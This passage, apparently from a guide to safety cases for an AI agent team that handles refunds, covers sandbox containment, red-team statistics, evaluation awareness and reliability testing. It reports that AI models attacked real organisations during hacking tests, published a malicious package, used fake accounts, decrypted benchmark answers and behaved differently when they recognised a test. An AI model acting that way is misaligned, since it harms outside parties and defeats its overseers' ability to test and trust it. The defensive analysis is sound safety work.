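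In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the model never contacted those systems and had no information about them, because they fetched the package themselves. Egress control should therefore also cover what agents publish. If the refund company's accounting software automatically imports case notes, a helper can affect that software through the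 notes without connecting to it.

In these incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and trying to open an outside web page would have revealed the fault. Anthropic found the incidents only in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In September, it reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

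Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Containment is attractive mainly because it can work even when an agent's reasoning goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It had been tightening security elsewhere since April, but this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do the following:

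- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, and keep the keys outside the sandbox.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model inspect the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because agents given an impossible one often look for other routes.
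- Tell the model what it must not do, and not just what it supposedly can't do.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also checked its recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no escapes, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which compromised outside systems. An ordinary company should probably worry more about configuration mistakes than about sophisticated escapes.

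The simplest fix is to remove the route. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use. The refund company can't go that far because its agents have to answer customers.

### A thousand agents behind one gateway

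The 1,000-agent team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of tight containment. Martin describes each agent as having its own lightweight virtual machine. An earlier design put all the agents on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Separate machines therefore also keep one agent from using up resources the others need.

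Each sandbox's only connection was to the gateway, which led only to the model, a code repository and a database. The software for writing and checking proofs was already installed in the sandbox, so the agents didn't need a shared download service like the one OpenAI's agents misused. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and had to request a merge into the shared version, where a grader checked the proof. An assessor could review this design fairly quickly, because it has one exit, three destinations and two shared stores.

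The agents were much less isolated from one another. Any agent could leave notes in the shared database, so a bad instruction from one could have spread widely. Anthropic could accept this risk because the database held notes about mathematics and the agents had no contact with customers, so the worst likely result was a wasted run.

A refund team needs almost everything that this design leaves out. It reads text from strangers, some of whom are hostile. It also holds private data and has to send messages and money to the outside world. A gateway can still restrict all of this, but it can't block everything, and any leak would be hidden in the traffic it permits.

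### Containment evidence for Claim B

The company can make Claim B much easier to defend by changing the design before it collects any evidence. It could wipe each helper after every request and restart it in a clean sandbox. A separate service would give the helper only the record for its current request, and the gateway would send the helper's reply only to the address in that record, which the helper couldn't change. Even a hostile helper would then have no other customer's data to send.

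Keeping the helpers separate can make fraud harder to detect. A fraudster who reports the same lost parcel from ten accounts may look honest to ten separate helpers. The company could have an ordinary program compare all the requests and send each helper only the label "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The helpers could then use shared information without passing customers' details around.

The first piece of evidence is a configuration check before each release. A program compares the live settings with the approved ones and stops the release if they differ. The check has to cover the virtual machines, permissions, tokens and egress rules, including any that contractors manage.

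The next step is a boundary test, in which a script inside a helper's sandbox tries to open an outside website, look up an outside address, read another customer's record, find a key, and leave a message for another helper. Then a capable model tries to get out, under supervision and with fake customer data. The company should also deliberately open one route and confirm that the test detects it, because a broken test would report that every route is closed.

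The third is a list of every function the agents can reach, with the way each could leak data. For the refund team, it might begin like this:

| Function | How it could leak data | Limit enforced outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next step | A helper uploads files to a stranger's account | Only model requests, with the company's own key |
| Look up a customer | A helper collects records it doesn't need | Only the record for the current request |
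| Check a delivery | A helper hides data in the query to the courier | Only a tracking number |
| Pay a refund | A helper puts data in the payment reference | Only the original payment method, with a fixed reference |
| Reply to the customer | A helper includes someone else's details | Only the address on file, from a clean sandbox |
| Write a case note | Another helper copies the note into a reply | Only staff can read it |

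The payment reference appears on the recipient's bank statement, so a helper that could write it freely could send a few words with every payment. This channel is easy to miss because few people think of a refund as a message.

Last, the company works out the maximum loss if every agent misbehaves at once. Suppose the database holds the records of 2 million customers. If the helpers can search it freely and one outside route is open, the maximum is all 2 million records. If they can get only the records for current requests, the maximum is 10,000 a day, or about 208 in the half hour it might take staff to stop them. With clean sandboxes and fixed addresses as well, no customer should receive anyone else's record while the limits hold. An intruder using a stolen account could still receive that customer's data, so the company has to state in its case whether this counts as a leak.

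The same exercise is useful for money. The maximum of $5 million a day assumes that agents can't open refund requests themselves. If they can, there is no maximum unless the payment service sets one.

The company should then repeat the calculation with each layer switched off in turn. If only the record service fails, a helper could put as many other customers' details in its reply as the length limit allows. If one failure exposes the whole database, the company is relying on a single layer, as Anthropic was.

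These calculations limit the size of a leak, but Claim B is about how often leaks happen, and nobody has good figures for how often a setting goes wrong. The company can at least limit how long a wrong setting lasts. One of Anthropic's models broke into a real system through an open connection in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The company should also run the scripted part of the boundary test every day, because a check before each release would miss changes that a vendor or contractor makes between releases.

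## What red-team results can and cannot show

A boundary test can show that a route out of the refund team's sandbox is closed, but some routes have to stay open so that the agents can pay refunds and answer customers. The company needs red-teamers to find out how someone could misuse those open routes. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because a more skilled or persistent attacker might have succeeded.

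### Five tests for a group

Researchers usually test whether an attacker can hijack a single agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) examines how far one successful injection spreads through a network of agents. The refund company needs both kinds of test, as well as tests of what happens when nobody is attacking. It should run all of them on a full copy of the agent team, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money.

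| Test | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| An outside injection spreads | Plant a harmless instruction in a customer's email | How many agents follow it, and how it reached them |
| One member is compromised | Replace one agent with one they control, with the same permissions | The losses before anyone shuts it out |
| A colleague is misleading | Send the same false statement once as a customer and once as a helper | How much more often the team believes the helper |
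| A shared resource is overloaded | Slow down the payment service | Duplicate payments and the time to recover |
| Goals conflict | Tell some helpers to keep payouts low and others to close cases quickly | Reversed decisions and wrongful refunds |

The key number in the first test is how many other agents each affected agent passes the instruction to, on average. If it is 0.5, one injection affects about two agents in total (1 / (1 − 0.5)). If it is above 1, the instruction could reach most of the team.

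*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes attempts to make a group of chatting agents reveal a secret. Most attempts failed, and in one case where an agent revealed the secret, the other two did not repeat it. But an attack that worked well on one agent was also likely to work on others, which is a risk for a system of 49 helpers with the same base model.

In the second test, the testers should compromise the lead, a helper and the checker in turn, because an attack's effect can depend on the agent's position. In the small robot teams of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an injection aimed at one robot could affect only the robots listed after it in the prompt. When the testers compromised the last of three robots, the other two took on more of the work. The team completed its task in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 5 without an attack. Five runs are too few to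 show that the effect is real. Still, a company that looked only at the refund team's overall results could miss a compromised helper if the other agents made up for it.

*Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) cites research in which attackers overloaded agents by pushing them into endless loops or far too many actions. A filter for suspicious messages may not catch these overloads, because they can spread through a group of agents without any text that looks malicious.

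There are few published red-team results for whole groups of agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports on a six-agent system that its testers attacked by 14 routes. At first, 31.2% of injections succeeded, and four changes to the system's architecture cut this to 4.2%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 17 independent attempts would still have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

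### The exact system and a stated attacker

Testers should attack exactly what the company will release, including any backup model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that when a filter flags a request as potentially dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against this setup in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards against prompt injection, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded.

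Every successful attack was against the older model, which handled about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. Someone who tested only Fable 5.1 would have thought the product was almost immune.

Tests can also run with settings the testers didn't intend. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' extended reasoning because a default had changed. The refund company should therefore log the model and settings behind each answer during the test, rather than rely on the test plan.

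The red-team report also has to include the number of attempts and the time, money, access and inside knowledge the testers had. The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. An earlier version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in only 9.26% of attempts on the same model and scenarios. After Gray Swan trained it for longer on more varied attacks, its success rate rose about sixfold.

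Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as unrealistically powerful, since it trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and real attackers usually don't know their target so well. This is fair, but refund fraudsters have other advantages. They can open many accounts, and they quickly learn whether a trick worked because the money either arrives or doesn't. They could also use agents, as Anthropic did when it set 45 agents with a shared forum to search 15 open-source projects for weaknesses. A reasonable refund test might allow 1,000 attempts over a month from 50 customer accounts, by people who have never seen the team's instructions.

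Without these details, even a perfect score is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. The same model, without the extra safeguards, failed in all 40 coding scenarios against Gray Swan's stronger attacker.

### Success by number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

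1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier results. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. It seems odd that an attacker who learns from earlier attempts would succeed less often than this calculation predicts for one who doesn't.

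Rounding could explain the whole difference. A rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%, and it gives 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

Alternatively, some scenarios may be much harder than others. Suppose 94% of them are unbreakable, and each attempt on the remaining 6% succeeds 1 time in 60. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 0.1%, and after 100 attempts the attacker will have broken about 4.9% of the scenarios.

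After 1,000 attempts, a persistent attacker's success rate would be about 42% if rounding is the explanation, but only 6% if most scenarios are unbreakable. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, so the refund company should let its testers make as many attempts as a real attacker could.

The table compares several Claude models with what independent attempts would give. The tests differ, so only the last three rows are directly comparable.

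| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The gap between 63% and 99.2% is too large to be explained by rounding, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. For Fable 5.1, rounding probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic's raw counts come to 5 successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 1.0%, which matches the reported figure.

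Newer models have improved on this kind of test, and the choice of model matters. Most of the other developers' models compared with Fable 5.1 had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. But the test also changes. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0% when the model came out, while the September system card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started including the backup models.

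A safeguard can look more effective than it is if a report gives only the share of attempts that succeed. One Anthropic safeguard checks what an agent reads for planted instructions. Against the stronger coding attacker, it cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, so it still broke 36 of the 40, compared with 38 without the safeguard.

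Whether the system meets Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average) depends heavily on the number of attacks. Suppose 1% of the refund team's requests contain an attack, which makes 100 attacks a day. If 0.1% of them led to a leak, the company would have about 36 leaks a year. To meet Claim B through the model's resistance alone, no more than 1 in 36,500 attacks could succeed. This is why most of the protection has to come from the network and file barriers around the agents.

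### An attack that arrives through the user

A low success rate for injections may not apply when the malicious instructions come from the agent's own user. In a phishing exercise at Anthropic, for example, an employee gave Claude a prompt from an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. Most of the prompt was routine setup steps, and Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

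Many defences inside and around a model look for actions that the user doesn't seem to want, such as a web page causing an agent to forward someone's emails. These defences had nothing to detect here, and Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The exercise is strong evidence that a model's good judgment is a poor defence when a trusted person passes on a bad instruction. It does not show how often employees fall for such emails, since it involved only one employee. All 25 runs also used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate is not an average over different attacks.

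The refund team is exposed to this in two ways. First, staff write the lead's instructions, so an attacker who fools one staff member could influence all 49 helpers. The company should include its own staff in the red-team exercise and require a second person to approve changes to those instructions. Second, the customer is also a kind of user, and a fraudster who lies about a lost parcel may not need to hide any instructions, because an agent that faithfully does what the customer wants will pay the refund.

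### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in production. cheema's blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses the latest figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

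In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The rates were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's recognition of the test to a particular choice. These rates exclude cases where recognition made no difference to the model's choices, so the overall rate of recognition could be higher.

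cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. Suppose that in those 43% of transcripts the model always behaved well only because it recognised the test, and would otherwise have misbehaved as often as in the other 57%. The true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 / 0.57). It would be higher still if the model mostly recognised the tests that tempted it most.

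peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a small experiment on the effect. It used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With this sentence, Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it only fell from 57% to 53%. The post describes the results as very tentative, after only a couple of days' work, but the refund company can easily copy the method. If adding a label changes how its agents behave, it should be less confident in the unlabelled results too, since the agents may have guessed.

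Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Other developers' models also recognise tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two outside testing organisations in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

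Evaluation awareness may be difficult to train out of models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes filtering the data for an early stage of training to remove examples in which a model mentioned being tested. The model still mentioned it more and more as training continued.

### The warning that pre-release audits missed

Anthropic had audited its models for dangerous behaviour before the summer's incidents, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. It later wrote that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, but thinks other gaps are likely.

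In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for the real world.

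Another of its experiments suggests that short tests may miss problems. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder that only certain systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The refund team takes about 20 actions per request, so testers should check whether the helpers still follow the refund policy near the end of a long case.

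Anthropic also admits that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had "relatively thin coverage" of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks. The refund company plans to run a team of agents around the clock, so its vendor's audit is probably least informative about the conditions that matter most to the company.

### More realistic tests and outside testers

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Ivanov reports building tests, called LURE, that he says are indistinguishable from production data. He adds that it would be acceptable for models to always suspect a test, even in real use, because they would then have no reason to behave differently in the two settings. This argument is good as long as the suspicion makes models careful, but Mythos 5 suspected that the real internet was a simulation and attacked real systems.

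The refund company can get much of this realism by replaying production traffic. It would take requests that its human staff have already handled, replace the customers' personal details, add attacks to some of the requests, and send them all through the copy of the team. The misspellings, odd complaints and timing would be real.

A replay becomes less realistic once an agent asks a question that the human employee didn't, because someone then has to invent the customer's answer. Anthropic had the same problem when it replayed its transcripts, and used a Claude model to simulate the replies. Past requests also contain only tricks that people have already tried, so replays can't replace testers who invent new ones.

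Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so it happened in only 1 of the other 79. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so its test caused some of the harm it was looking for. The refund company's testers should not be able to reach real customers.

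Outside testing doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

The terms of access also matter. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. METR discloses all this and says the work was unpaid. Readers can therefore tell that the check was limited, which they couldn't if the report only called it "independent testing".

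### What a red-team report should contain

A reviewer should accept a red-team report on the refund team only if it contains at least the following:

| Item | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| System | Every model, setting, instruction, tool, permission and safeguard, and how many requests each model answered |
| Attacker | The testers' attempts, time, money, access, skill and inside knowledge |
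| Failures | What counted as a failure, fixed before the test, and which hazards nobody tested |
| Results | Successes and attempts as raw counts, and the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts |
| Spread | Which agent the testers attacked first, how many others it affected, and how fast |
| Safeguards | Results with each safeguard on and off |
| Realism | How often the agents seemed to recognise the test, and whether a label changed their behaviour |
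| Repairs | What the company changed after each success, and the results of new attacks on the repaired system |
| Independence | Who did the testing, who paid, and who could edit or block the report |
| Planted weaknesses | How many deliberate faults the testers found |

For the last item, someone outside the red team secretly adds faults to the copy of the system, such as a helper with too much access or a checker that skips large payments. If the testers find only three of ten added faults, they have probably missed many of the real weaknesses too. The reviewer also needs the raw counts to work out how uncertain each rate is, especially when the testers report no successes.

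## How many failure-free runs are needed

Red-teamers look for ways to make the refund team fail. The company also needs to know how often the team fails on ordinary requests, so it has to run many of them and count the failures. Even if it sees none, the number of runs limits how low a failure rate the company can infer.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose each request has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that one request goes right is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is tiny, a team with error rate p would almost never produce a clean run, so a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which gives

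(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top is about −3, and the bottom is very close to −p when p is small, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, a company that sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Claim A (at most 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 requests) therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free requests, which is roughly seven hours of traffic. Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average, or about 2.7 in 10 million requests) needs about 11 million requests without a leak, which is three years of full operation.

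The seven hours don't include marking the results. Someone has to check whether each of the 3,000 decisions followed the refund policy, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

"95% confident" means only that a team exactly at the limit would pass the test 1 time in 20. If the company tested 14 versions at that limit, the chance that at least one passed would be 51%, so it should report every version it tested, not just the one that passed.

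### When some runs fail

If the company sees k failures, it has to add up the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k, and set the total to 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. Each failure raises the number of runs needed.

| Failures seen | Requests needed for Claim A | Years needed for Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
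| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 17.0 |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but many good teams fail it. A team that makes 1 wrongful refund in 2,000 requests has half the failure rate Claim A allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 requests without one. If the company ran 17,000 requests and allowed up to ten failures, the same team would pass about 76% of the time, and a team at the limit would still pass only 5%.

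The company has to choose the number of requests and the number of failures it will allow before the test starts. If it keeps extending the test until the result looks good, the 5% figure no longer holds. It also has to restart the count from zero after it repairs a fault, because the repair may have introduced a new one.

### Ultra-high reliability

Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that failure rate, testing one copy until it first failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

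Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In their example, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

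Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that makes few decisions in service may be testable even at these levels if engineers can test it very quickly. The refund company could similarly run 100 copies of the whole team on invented requests and get through 11 million in about 11 days. At 10 cents a request, this would cost $1.1 million. It might be worth it, but it would only show that the team rarely leaks data on invented requests.

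### The mileage calculation for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same bound to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

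Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before putting the cars on sale. Waymo has since driven almost the first distance, but mostly while already carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but it does not settle the death rate because Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Waymo has also almost certainly changed the software over those miles.

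More frequent failures are much easier to measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Those crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%.

### Why copies of one model are not independent trials

All these calculations assume independent trials. If the company sends one blurred receipt to all 49 helpers, it gets 49 results but learns little more than it would from one, because copies of a model often make the same choice, as they did in Anthropic's experiments.

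A similar problem arises when testers write a few cases and vary the details. Suppose they write 200 basic cases and make 50 versions of each by changing the names and amounts, for 10,000 runs in total. If m is the number of runs in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group, the uncertainty in the measured failure rate (its variance) is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

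design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 50 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 10,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 1,700 independent ones (10,000 / 5.9). If none of them failed, the company could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 570, which isn't low enough for Claim A. For that, the company would need about 17,700 failure-free runs of this kind, or 3,000 on unrelated requests.

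The correlation is hard to estimate, because a test without failures can't show whether failures would come in groups. The company could estimate it from milder errors, such as unnecessary database lookups, and hope that serious errors behave similarly.

Drawing requests at random from real traffic mostly solves this problem for the average error rate, even though one model handles them all. But failures can still cluster in production. A system might issue no wrongful refunds for months, then 500 in a day once fraudsters find a trick.

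### Whether different models fail independently

One remedy is to have a different model check the helpers' work. Software engineers tested a similar idea in 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

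Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the programmers share no ideas, because some inputs are harder than others. Say 1% of refund requests are hard, and each of two checkers gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. Each checker's error rate is then 1 in 1,000. Both are wrong on 1 request in 10,000, a hundred times the rate of 1 in a million you would get if their errors were independent across all requests.

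Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

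Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the design effect to measure how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The models judged how two sentences relate, which people often disagree about, so the figure for refunds could be quite different.

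Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. Pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The effect on a checker can be large. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

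p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The refund team's fault tree was based on the assumption that the errors of the helper (1 request in 100) and the checker (1 in 20) were independent, so both would be wrong on only 0.5 requests in 1,000. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, using readings of their internal activity. If the helper's and checker's errors were that correlated, both would be wrong on about 6 requests in 1,000. If all of these were wrongful refunds, the team would have about six times as many as Claim A allows. It could then meet the claim only if the correlation were below about 0.02.

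Choosing a checker from another model family probably helps a little. In the same experiments, models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, but switching families barely changed how often both accepted a false statement. Those models made many errors, so they would often have been wrong together by chance. At the refund team's lower error rates, correlation accounts for most of the joint errors, and reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of them. The company still has to measure how often the helper and checker fail together rather than multiply their separate error rates.

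### When production traffic differs from test traffic

A test result applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to convert a test result from one setting to another.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test requests concern gifts, where the person asking isn't the buyer, and the team handles all 3,000 correctly. The overall result supports Claim A, but 30 clean runs show only that the error rate on gifts is below about 9.5%. If gifts rise to 20% of requests after Christmas, they alone could cause up to 19 wrongful refunds in 1,000 requests, and that would still be consistent with the test results. The company should therefore test each important type of request separately, and include more of the rare types than normal traffic contains. It can then recalculate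 the overall rate whenever the mix changes.

This doesn't work well for fraud, because fraudsters look for the requests that the team gets wrong and send more of them. For deliberate attacks, the company has to rely on red-team results.

The refund team will also change. If the vendor replaces the base model every three months, each version handles only about 900,000 requests. Even with no leaks, the company could claim only that the current version leaks data at most 12 times a year. To combine three years of results from a dozen versions, the company would have to assume that the newest is no worse than the others, which is what it needs to show.

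### What prior evidence can add

The company already has some evidence from checking its sandboxes and permissions, and Bayesian methods can combine this prior evidence with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no prior evidence who sees a system run for a year without failure should expect only an even chance of another failure-free year. Strong prior evidence can justify a higher estimate, but people can easily overstate how strong theirs is.

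Conservative Bayesian methods limit that danger. The company states only a belief it can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. For example, the company might be 80% sure, before launch, that the refund team will leak data at most once in ten years. The calculation then assumes a rate of exactly one leak in ten years if the belief is right, and just over one a year if it is wrong. Of the rates that break Claim B, one just over one a year is the hardest to detect.

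The probability of going T years without a leak is e^(−0.1T) for a team with the lower rate and about e^(−T) for a team with the higher rate. Each leak-free year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Claim B by e^0.9, or about 2.5. The table gives the leak-free time needed to become 95% sure of Claim B.

| Initial confidence in at most one leak in ten years | Leak-free operation needed |
|---|---|
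| 50% | 39 months |
| 80% | 21 months |
| 90% | 10 months |
| 95% | None |

Most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief, so the company has to justify that belief carefully. A good record with similar systems is rarely enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone starts with no opinion and sees n similar projects succeed, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier refund teams, each shown to leak at most once in ten years, and no company has a record like that. The containment evidence is a better basis for the initial belief, if the company has tested the barriers on the running system and hasn't already counted those tests as part of its leak-free operation.

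### Which claims testing can support alone

Testing alone can support a claimed failure rate if the company can run enough realistic trials before the system changes. With a new model every three months, the lowest failure rate it could establish from all its production traffic is about 1 in 300,000 requests, and it would have to check every request to do so.

The company could readily establish Claim A. It could draw 17,000 past requests at random, add extra requests involving gifts and other rare types, and allow up to ten wrongful refunds in the random sample. At five minutes per request, nine people could check the random sample in about a month. The result would hold for that version of the agent team and that mix of requests, as long as the share of fraudulent requests stayed within a stated limit.

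Testing alone cannot establish Claim B, let alone a stricter claim. To show that the whole database leaks at most once a century, the company would need 300 years without such a leak. Tests can still reveal a team that leaks once a week on average, since it would have only about a 5% chance of going three weeks without a leak.

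## Measuring how much the monitoring catches

Tests before launch can't establish Claim B, so the refund company has to keep monitoring its agents after launch. Writing only "we monitor every agent" in the deployment case proves little, because a log that nobody reads won't stop a wrongful refund. The company should state its monitoring coverage, which is the share of harmful actions that it records, examines, recognises and acts on in time.

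### Five steps from a harmful action to a response

The table shows how the company could measure each step. The 83% is the share of real overreaching actions that Anthropic's approval classifier for coding agents caught in one test. The other values are invented.

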